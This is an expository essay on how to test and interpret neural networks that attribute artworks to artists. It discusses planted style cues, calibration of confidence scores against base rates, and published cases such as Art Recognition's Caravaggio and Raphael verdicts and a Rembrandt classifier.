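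*StyleDecoupler* (2026) describes style as deeply entangled with content in current representations. It tries to separate the two by taking a vision-language model's representation of an image and removing whatever it shares with an image-only model's representation. This assumes that image-only models suppress style. If two paintings stayed close together after this step, shared content would be a less likely explanation. The assumption is debatable, though, because Johnson predicted style fairly well from the Gram matrices of an image-only network.

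A more direct test starts with one unexpected group of paintings. Suppose a network groups 30 paintings from two movements, and 27 of them come from one museum that supplied only a fifth of the dataset. If the museum's scans caused the grouping, the network should stop grouping the paintings when it is given new photographs of them taken elsewhere. If the group remains, historians could judge which pairs of paintings look alike, without knowing which pairs the network had matched. Some pairs would come from the group, and others would share a subject but not a group. The scans and a visual resemblance between the paintings may both contribute.

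It matters that these historians had no part in training the model. *Enhancing Artwork Style Clustering via Neural Representation Re-Alignment* (Dangeti, Gajula and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback about human preferences to bring a model's groups closer to people's idea of style. This may well produce more useful groups, but agreement with the same people would no longer be independent evidence that the model had found a likeness by itself.

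### Planting a known cue

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by making the pictures themselves and planting the cue. The captioned photographs that tested TCAV and the network that could not use the bottom of its image, both described earlier, worked roughly this way. In both experiments, and in the artificial ToyShapes task that Lobet and Chiaromonte use, the correct answer concerns a particular part of the image. In ToyShapes, for example, a good explanation detects the relevant pixels. An explanation method could pass all three tests and still fail on a style cue such as hatching.

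Someone could plant a cue that covers the page by taking ordinary comic pages and assigning each at random to one of two invented illustrators, A and B. Every shaded area on A's pages gets fine diagonal lines, and every shaded area on B's gets dots of the same average darkness. Because the assignment is random, nothing but the shading should distinguish new pages by A from new pages by B.

After training a network on these pages, the experimenter checks that it uses the texture. Accuracy should fall to about 50% on new pages with plain grey shading, and most answers should flip on pages with the textures swapped. The explanation methods are worth running only if both happen. A heatmap passes if its values before rescaling are fairly even across the shaded areas, although it cannot show that the cue is the direction of the lines. A concept method passes if people who don't know what was planted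 name the lines when shown its top crops.

A distracting property that is equally common in both classes makes the test stricter, but it can also make the correct answer less obvious. Suppose A's ink is warmer than B's and adds 0.3 to a page's average warmth, while yellowed paper adds between 0 and 0.6 in either class. A page with a warmth of 0.5 could be A's on paper of 0.2 or B's on paper of 0.5. A good network might measure the paper's warmth in the margins and subtract it, which leaves 0.3 for A and 0 for B. The margins alone don't predict the class, but an explanation of this network that includes them is correct. To decide what counts as a correct answer, the experimenter has to alter the margins and see whether the score changes.

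The closest published test of whole-image style is probably in Dangeti and colleagues' 2024 paper, though it tests how models represent style rather than how well methods explain a decision. The researchers took ten pictures with distinct styles from each of four art collections and used a style-transfer program to apply each style to 100 photographs. This gave 4,000 images in 40 known groups. The same photographs appear in different styles, so a model that sorted by content would put the images in the wrong groups. The researchers also made a second set of images with another program. This is useful because each program is built on a different definition of style, and features taken from one program could have an advantage on the images it made.

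Few tests of explanation methods seem to plant texture or another whole-image cue, and passing such a test would be only partial evidence that a method works on real art. An artificial cue is usually strong, consistent and unrelated to anything else on the page. A real illustrator's hatching varies, and it comes with a particular outline, palette and choice of subject, so factorisation may merge them all into a single concept. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot find hatching when it is the only difference between two classes is unlikely to find it in a real book.

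Experimenters can narrow the gap by planting weaker cues until the method fails. They might put hatching on 100% of A's pages and none of B's, then on 80% and 20%, then on 60% and 40%. Afterwards they could add a second cue that usually appears with hatching. If the method fails at 60% and 40%, and the two illustrators' real pages differ by about that much, then not finding hatching is weak evidence that the real classifier ignores it. Even a method that passes all these tests has been tested on specially trained networks, so its explanation of the original classifier still needs the effect check.

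## Explaining a verdict on who made a picture

The three known versions of *The Lute Player* show the same young musician in white robes, in almost identical compositions. Art historians broadly agree that Caravaggio painted the versions in the Hermitage Museum and the Wildenstein Collection, and that the one at Badminton House in England is a copy. In September 2025, the Swiss company Art Recognition claimed there was an almost 86% chance that the Badminton House version was authentic. It also judged, with less certainty, that the Wildenstein version was probably a copy.

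Holland notes in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*, a CNN article from March 2026, that a downgraded attribution can take several zeros off a painting's value. In late 2024, a Swiss auction house used Art Recognition's research to support the sale of three works. The company says there was little other evidence for the attribution of one of them, a watercolour said to be by Marianne von Werefkin.

### How Art Recognition reaches a score

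The company has trained models for more than 200 artists. Each model learns from a positive set of undisputed or widely accepted paintings and a negative set of similar works by other people, which may include forgeries, students' copies, paintings by followers and AI-generated imitations. The company balances the subjects in the two sets so a model can't succeed just by recognising religious scenes. It also trains on small patches and on flipped or rotated copies of each picture.

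These choices affect which cues a model can learn. Flipping, for example, makes a model less likely to use which side the light comes from or which way the brushstrokes slant, though either could be typical of a painter. According to Gallerix's *Artificial intelligence casts doubt on Jan van Eyck’s authorship*, the system combines a convolutional network with a vision transformer. If so, a heatmap of the convolutional part alone would leave out some of the evidence.

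Holland reports that the Caravaggio model learned to recognise shapes, colour palettes and compositional structures. That list does not explain why one *Lute Player* scored higher than another. Carina Popovici, the company's chief executive, admitted that her team sometimes has to guess what produced a result, because "we don't really, really know for sure".

The two versions share a composition, so composition can hardly explain the different verdicts. The cause could be the handling of the paint, the colour, damage, old restoration or the photographs. Because the compositions line up, someone with access to the model could paste the lute from the Badminton House version into the image of the Wildenstein version and run the model again, then do the same with the face and the robe. This would avoid the grey boxes that make most masking tests hard to interpret, though the seams would still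 need a control. Matching the overall colour of the two photographs first would show whether colour alone explains the different verdicts.

Angelamaria Aceto, a researcher at the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford, told CNN that connoisseurship is about putting things in context and that AI cannot replace an educated, critical eye. The curator Sharon Hecker objected that a model trained to recognise a consistent style may fail when an artist changes style, and that outsiders can't check the company's results without its models and datasets. Publishing the data would only partly answer her second objection, because other researchers could repeat the training but might end up with another network that nobody could explain.

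Popovici replies that the datasets are a product of scholarship and that she wants the system to be one tool among several. The system has sometimes agreed with human experts. The company gave a disputed Van Gogh in Oslo a 97% chance of being genuine, and conventional research later supported the attribution. Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck’s Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán* describes another case, in which a vocal critic of AI reached the same answer as the company's model. But the critic had helped to shape the model's parameters, so the two answers were not fully independent.

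### What 86% measures

Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can’t tell you* gives the Badminton House score as 85.7% and argues that the number is precise but its meaning is less clear. If the model is calibrated, about 857 of every 1,000 pictures with this score are genuine. A network's raw scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, so someone has to compare them with the correct answers on many pictures and adjust them if necessary.

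Even a calibrated score depends on the mixture of pictures used to calibrate it. Let $p$ be the score, $\pi$ the share of genuine works in that mixture and $\pi'$ the share among the pictures that someone now wants to judge. The adjusted probability $p'$ is given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 85.7% means odds of 6 to 1. Suppose that half of the pictures used for calibration were genuine.

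| Share of genuine works among the new pictures | Odds for a picture with this score | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 25% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 10% | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 5% | 6 to 19 | 24% |

Holland mentions that the customers of such companies are often hoping to sell under-researched paintings inherited from relatives. Few of these are likely to be by Caravaggio, so the lower rows are probably more accurate for these paintings.

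For a well-studied picture, the starting share can represent a historian's belief based on other evidence. If documents and technical evidence suggest a 10% chance that Caravaggio painted the Badminton House version, a score of 85.7% would raise this to 40%. The gap between the model's result and the historian's estimate would then be much smaller than the headlines implied. The calculation works only if the 10% excludes any judgment of style, because otherwise the same evidence counts twice. It also assumes that the new pictures differ from the training pictures only in the share that are by the artist. The formula can't correct for a kind of copy that was missing from the negatives.

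A low score does not show whether a picture is an assistant's work, a later copy or a badly cleaned original. Art Recognition analysed two almost identical, unsigned paintings of Saint Francis receiving the stigmata, one in Philadelphia and one in Turin, both traditionally attributed to Jan van Eyck. Digi24's *Autenticitatea picturilor lui Van Eyck, puse la îndoială de o analiză AI* reports results of 91% and 86% against van Eyck. Popovici had expected the analysis to attribute one of them to him. Till-Holger Borchert, a leading van Eyck scholar, thought the results supported the theory that van Eyck's workshop made both, while critics pointed out that damage and restoration can affect an analysis of brushwork.

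The company also gave van Eyck's *Arnolfini Portrait* an 89% chance of being authentic. That supports the model only if the painting was not in its training set. Few of van Eyck's works survive, so leaving this one out makes an already small training set smaller.

### Two verdicts on one Madonna

In 2023, two groups used AI to analyse the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child that some people attribute to Raphael. Researchers at the University of Bradford used facial recognition to compare it with Raphael's *Sistine Madonna* and concluded that the two were "undoubtedly" by the same artist. The other group, Art Recognition, found an 85% chance that the tondo was not by Raphael.

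The two systems measured different things. Facial recognition normally has to identify a person despite changes in lighting, camera and picture quality, so a good system is insensitive to much of what a connoisseur would call handling. An accurate copy of the *Sistine Madonna*'s face should therefore match the original closely, whoever painted it. Art Recognition made a similar argument, calling a facial likeness between two Renaissance paintings "hardly surprising". The Bradford result is evidence that the faces share a design. To use it as evidence of authorship, we would need to know how closely the original matches the faces in known copies and in Madonnas by Raphael's followers.

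Popovici told The Art Newspaper (*A question of attribution how useful can AI tools be*, 2023) that her company, Art Recognition, had worked from an image available online and that its system considered many elements besides faces. She did not say which elements counted against Raphael. Compression may have removed fine brushwork from the online image, which could make a genuine painting look unlike the high-resolution photographs in the training set. Running the model on images of several undisputed Raphaels, reduced to the same quality, would test this.

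Both results can also be correct as measurements. Another painter could have followed Raphael's design, in which case the faces would match but the brushwork would not. The company later made its Raphael dataset public, so other researchers can examine the positive and negative examples. Without ablations, though, they would still have to guess which property of the tondo lowered the score.

### A Rembrandt classifier that comes with maps

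Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) tried to give curators visual arguments as well as a score. Their study, *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Arthur Wheelock was a curator at the National Gallery of Art in Washington for over forty years, and his co-authors include two professors of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University.

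The fullest press account is *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (2026), in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor. The team collected 1,325 images of paintings, including 311 accepted Rembrandts, 158 works by his pupils and 223 by his teachers and contemporaries. The rest included works by artists who influenced him or whose style had looked similar in earlier computer analyses. The team trained a neural network on most of these images to give each painting a score between 0 and 1. The article does not specify the network's design.

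The researchers tested the network on 200 paintings it had not seen. They also let it set aside the ones it was unsure of, about one in six. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| Paintings | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 183 | 91.5% |
| Those it did not set aside (about 167) | about 160 | 95.8% |
| Those it set aside (about 33) | about 23 | about 70% |

The 95.8% figure depends on letting the network decline to answer, a condition that is easily left out. Alto Adige's *L'IA aiuta ad attribuire i dipinti, precisione al 96% su Rembrandt*, for example, gives the higher figure without mentioning it. The network's errors were concentrated among works by Rembrandt's pupils and works from the 1620s to 1650, which are also the paintings most like those in real disputes. It confidently rejected works by Delacroix, Raphael and van Eyck every time.

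Arias–Rosales and colleagues also report that the network found up to 97.9% of the genuine Rembrandts (its recall). If the test set had the same proportion of Rembrandts as the whole collection, it contained 47, and a recall of 97.9% means the network found 46 of them. A program that always answered "not Rembrandt" would then have been right about 76% of the time. Because of the words "up to", it is uncertain whether the recall and the 183 correct answers came from the same settings. If they did, 16 of the 17 errors were other people's paintings that the network accepted as Rembrandts, and a verdict of "Rembrandt" would have been right 46 times out of 62, or 74%.

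These figures depend heavily on the negatives. Colizzi and Soares da Costa (2026) tested several kinds of model on attributions within Rembrandt's school. Their best, a ResNet50 pretrained on photographs, reached about 72%. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the Carnegie Mellon figure would probably also have been lower without Delacroix among the negatives.

Wheelock judged 186 paintings, including every one the network had got wrong, without seeing the network's scores. He agreed with the museum catalogues 98.3% of the time, and the network's answers matched his 86.6% of the time. But a specialist with his experience must have recognised many of the paintings and known what the catalogues recorded, whereas the network had only the image.

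The labels are partly judgments of style. The Rembrandt Research Project, which began in 1968, greatly reduced the number of paintings accepted as Rembrandt's. Its members often disagreed about style, and their disagreement alone could remove a painting from the list. If the catalogues reflect such decisions, the accepted works may be more uniform than what Rembrandt painted, and a network trained on them will tend to reject his experiments. Apollo's *Is AI really ready to solve the problems* raises a related worry that a system built to imitate human judgment will repeat the mistakes that forgers exploit.

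#### What the maps added

For each painting, the program maps the areas that raised or lowered the score. In a portrait of a man in a feathered hat, the strongest evidence for Rembrandt was in the face, parts of the cloak and hat, and details of the gold chain and medal. Half of the most influential points were on the face and eyes. Múlt-kor notes that this fits art historians' view that Rembrandt usually painted the faces himself.

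The network's focus on the face fits the historians' reading, but it also fits other explanations. A face is often the brightest and most detailed part of a dark portrait, so a network might focus on it whoever the painter was. To support the historians' reading, the maps for paintings by Rembrandt's pupils would have to show something different, such as evidence against Rembrandt in the face and evidence for him in passages he is thought to have retouched.

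The researchers also covered parts of the portrait one at a time and scored it again. No single detail decided the result, but covering the feather raised the score, which led them to ask whether a pupil had painted it. This result is more useful than the map alone because it measures an effect on the output, but it does not connect the feather with a pupil. Feathered hats may simply have been less common among the 311 Rembrandts than among the other works, or the mask may have hidden a bright edge that lowered the score for some other reason. Covering feathers in undisputed Rembrandts would help test the pupil explanation. If the score rose there too, the network would be reacting to feathers rather than to another painter's work.

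The press reports also describe how a curator might use the program. If the map repeatedly marked a sitter's hands as unlike Rembrandt's work, the curator could remove them from the image and run the network again. A higher score would be a reason to examine the hands under X-ray or compare them with hands painted by assistants. This seems a sensible use of a heatmap, because the map only has to suggest where to look next.

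The study's best-known verdict concerns *Portrait of a Girl*, which an auctioneer found in an attic in Maine in 2024. Spider's Web's *AI sprawdziła obraz ze strychu. To Rembrandt?* reports that he offered it as a work in the style of Rembrandt, estimated at $10,000 to $15,000, and that it sold for $1.41 million including fees. The sale came before the analysis, so the bidders were not relying on the network. A label on the frame records a loan to the Philadelphia Museum of Art in 1970, but according to takoekino.pro's *Когда ИИ учится «читать» Рембрандта*, the museum could not confirm the loan.

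The network gave the portrait 84.7%. The researchers calibrated its scores to avoid overconfidence, so this number is more meaningful than a raw output. But they used paintings with accepted attributions for the calibration, and there is no comparable collection of attic finds whose makers are known. The network also had no information about the pigments, the age of the oak panel or the history of ownership. Philip LeDuc, one of the engineers, called the result a statistical observation rather than an authentication.

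### Limiting the evidence in advance

Another approach is to restrict the network's input, so that part of the explanation is known before training. Ziaee, Elgammal and Mazzone (2025), in *A Fine grained Artist Identification Method for Authentication and Attribution*, do this with hatching in drawings and prints. They hypothesize that artists draw hatching lines spontaneously and so leave personal characteristics in them. They use convolutional networks to detect the hatching and to identify the artist from the hatching alone.

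If the second network receives only hatched areas, it can't use the signature, the costume or the composition. A caption such as "the hatching resembles this artist's" therefore needs much less additional evidence than it would if the network received the whole sheet. However, the method does not apply to drawings without hatching, and it leaves out everything else a connoisseur would consider.

The caption still leaves open what about the hatching mattered. It could be the spacing, curvature or length of the strokes, or the pressure of the pen. It could also be the colour of the paper between the lines, or the resolution of the scan. The hatching may also carry some information about content, because it often curves around the cheek or sleeve that it shades. In a print, the lines may be the work of an engraver reproducing someone else's design.

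Hatching is simple enough for fairly exact ablations. A researcher could redraw every line at a constant width, keeping its path, and measure the change in the score. If the score stayed about the same, it would not depend on the variations in width that come from pressure. Straightening the lines and evening out their spacing would test the effects of curvature and irregular spacing. Accurate copies by other artists would test the hypothesis about spontaneity, since a copyist who follows each line slowly should not reproduce the original artist's habits.

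#### Comparing parts of one painting

PATCH, short for "pairwise assignment training for classifying heterogeneity", is a method for finding differences within a single painting, using patches of its surface about a centimetre across. Van Horn, Smith and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *PATCH* (2025), and *Science Advances* published the study in April 2026. They designed it for workshop paintings, where several people may have worked on one canvas and no reliable examples of each person's work survive. Ordinary training requires such examples. An algorithm that groups patches without labels avoids this problem, but Van Horn (2026) points out that its settings can be tuned to produce more or fewer groups.

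The pairwise approach trains a network to tell two areas of the painting apart. It might learn from patches of a robe and a sky, then assign new patches to the right area. If it is right about half the time, it has found no difference, but if it is right 95% of the time, the two surfaces differ in some way. Repeating this for many pairs shows which parts of the painting resemble each other.

The labels are beyond dispute because they record only which area a patch came from. Nobody has to choose negative examples or trust a catalogue's attributions, and the patches are too small to show a face or a pose. The method can suggest that two areas were made differently, but identifying who made them takes other evidence.

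A network's ability to tell two areas of a painting apart does not show why they differ. One person may use a stiff brush for the robe and a soft one for the sky. Pigments dry differently, canvas can stretch, and a restorer may have worked on one corner. Neighbouring patches share these conditions, so a network might distinguish two areas of sky that the same person painted on the same day. Comparing areas with the same subject and pigment, at various distances from each other, would show how much difference to expect from one painter. Someone must still decide how far above 50% the accuracy has to be to count as evidence of a second painter.

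Paintings with a documented division of labour are useful for checking methods like this. *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human-Robot Collaborative Paintings* (2026) distinguishes human from robotic painting within a single work, where researchers can know who or what made each part. A robot's strokes may differ from a person's much more than an apprentice's differ from a master's, so success on these paintings would not guarantee success on paintings from a workshop. The paper also warns against overconfidence in automated authentication.

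#### Five numbers for a drawing

Ugail, Ritch-Frel and Matuzava (2026), in *Handcrafted Feature-Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings*, went further and replaced the picture with five measurements. (Ugail works at the University of Bradford, where the facial analysis of the Raphael also took place.)

| Measurement | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Fourier energy | How strongly tone varies at different scales, from broad shading to fine marks |
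| Shannon entropy | How varied the grey levels are |
| Contrast | How far the grey levels spread around their average |
| Homogeneity | How similar neighbouring pixels are |
| Fractal dimension | How the marks fill the sheet at different scales |

The last of these comes from covering the drawing with a grid and counting the boxes that contain a mark. If $N(\varepsilon)$ is the count for boxes of width $\varepsilon$, the dimension is roughly

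$$D \approx \log_2\frac{N(\varepsilon/2)}{N(\varepsilon)}$$

Halving the width of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a straight line, so the line's dimension is 1. For a solid black area the number quadruples, which gives a dimension of 2. If it triples for a sketch, the sketch's dimension is about 1.58.

For each of ten artists, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on 20 drawings. An autoencoder trained only on Michelangelo's drawings, for example, should reconstruct the five numbers for another Michelangelo well and those for a Constable badly. A large error counts against the attribution. Training requires no drawings by other artists, which is an advantage when nobody knows who else might have made the picture.

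The researchers tested each autoencoder on nine drawings by its own artist and 81 by the other nine. The ten autoencoders accepted 83.3% of the genuine drawings (75 of 90) and 9.5% of the others (77 of 810), so more than half of the 152 acceptances were wrong. At the same rates, about 90% of acceptances would be correct if the test had equal numbers of genuine and other drawings. The proportion of genuine drawings has as large an effect here as in the *Lute Player* table.

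These other drawings were not especially hard to reject, either. The ten artists range from the Renaissance to the nineteenth century, and learning to reject a Whistler does little to prepare a network to distinguish Michelangelo's work from that of someone who copied him.

An expert can recalculate the five numbers and see which one is unusual, but can't do this with the thousands of activations in a convolutional network. However, the five numbers don't record where the marks are or what they depict, so two very different drawings could share all five. The researchers also reduced every drawing to 224 by 224 pixels. On a sheet 30 centimetres high, one pixel would cover about 1.3 millimetres, which is wider than many pen strokes. The measurements may therefore describe shading density better than line quality.

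Even when the number is clear, its cause remains somewhat uncertain. Low contrast could mean a light touch, faded ink or an underexposed photograph. Ugail and colleagues cropped the borders to reduce the influence of mounts, margins and museums' photographic habits, but they still call for tighter control of digitisation. All the drawings by Sully, Richards and Whistler came from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, so the autoencoders for these artists could have learned something about that museum's images. Other artists' drawings from the same museum provide a partial check. If the autoencoders did learn something about the museum's images, they should wrongly accept those drawings more often than drawings from elsewhere.

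### Questions for an attribution report

A report should list the training pictures, not just give their number. If the Hermitage version of the *Lute Player* was among the positives, its near-identical composition could raise the score of the Badminton House version. It would matter just as much whether the Wildenstein version was included, since the company later questioned it. A reader should also ask who decided that the positives were genuine and whether the result changes when the least certain ones are left out. *Painting authentication using CNNs and sliding window feature extraction* points out that large pretrained networks are very likely to overfit when there are only a handful of verified works.

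The negative examples should include work by the painter whom sceptics suspect. If historians think a pupil made the picture, a model trained without that pupil's work can't distinguish between the pupil and the master. Its score compares the master only with the painters in the negative set. A separate accuracy figure for pupils and copyists is worth requesting, because easy negatives can raise the overall accuracy and hide poor results on these two groups.

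The source of the images can matter as much as the choice of paintings. The Carnegie Mellon images came from 102 museums and collections, so the network is less likely to have recognized the Rembrandts by a single museum's photography. It would be better still if the same museums supplied Rembrandts and other works in similar proportions. The disputed picture also needs a photograph of comparable quality. Scoring two or three independent photographs of it, taken before and after cleaning if they exist, would show how much the score depends on the photograph rather than the painting.

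The report should state which pictures were held out for testing. If patches or rotated copies of a painting appear in both the training and test sets, the accuracy will be too high, and the same can happen with two versions of one composition. The report should also give the mixture of genuine and other works, the errors of each kind, and the number of pictures that the system declined to judge. A range of scores from several retrained copies of the model is more informative than one score reported to a decimal place.

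Ablations should test the reasons that the report gives for its verdict. In *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution*, Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues (2025) write that their convolutional network identifies "micro-level stylistic features" of the master's hand. High accuracy can't confirm this, because a network that relied on composition or colour might be just as accurate. One test would be to blur the fine brushwork while leaving the larger forms intact, with an equally strong change to the colour as a control. A company could run such tests for a client without revealing its model.

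A heatmap in the report is more useful alongside the same kind of map for a painting by the most likely alternative artist. Suppose the maps highlight the face in the disputed portrait and, just as strongly but with the opposite effect on the score, the face in a portrait by Rembrandt's pupil Govert Flinck. The network has then used the faces to distinguish the two painters, but the maps don't show whether it used the modelling of the skin, the light in the eyes or the age of the varnish. To find out, a historian would have to change each of these separately and check the score.
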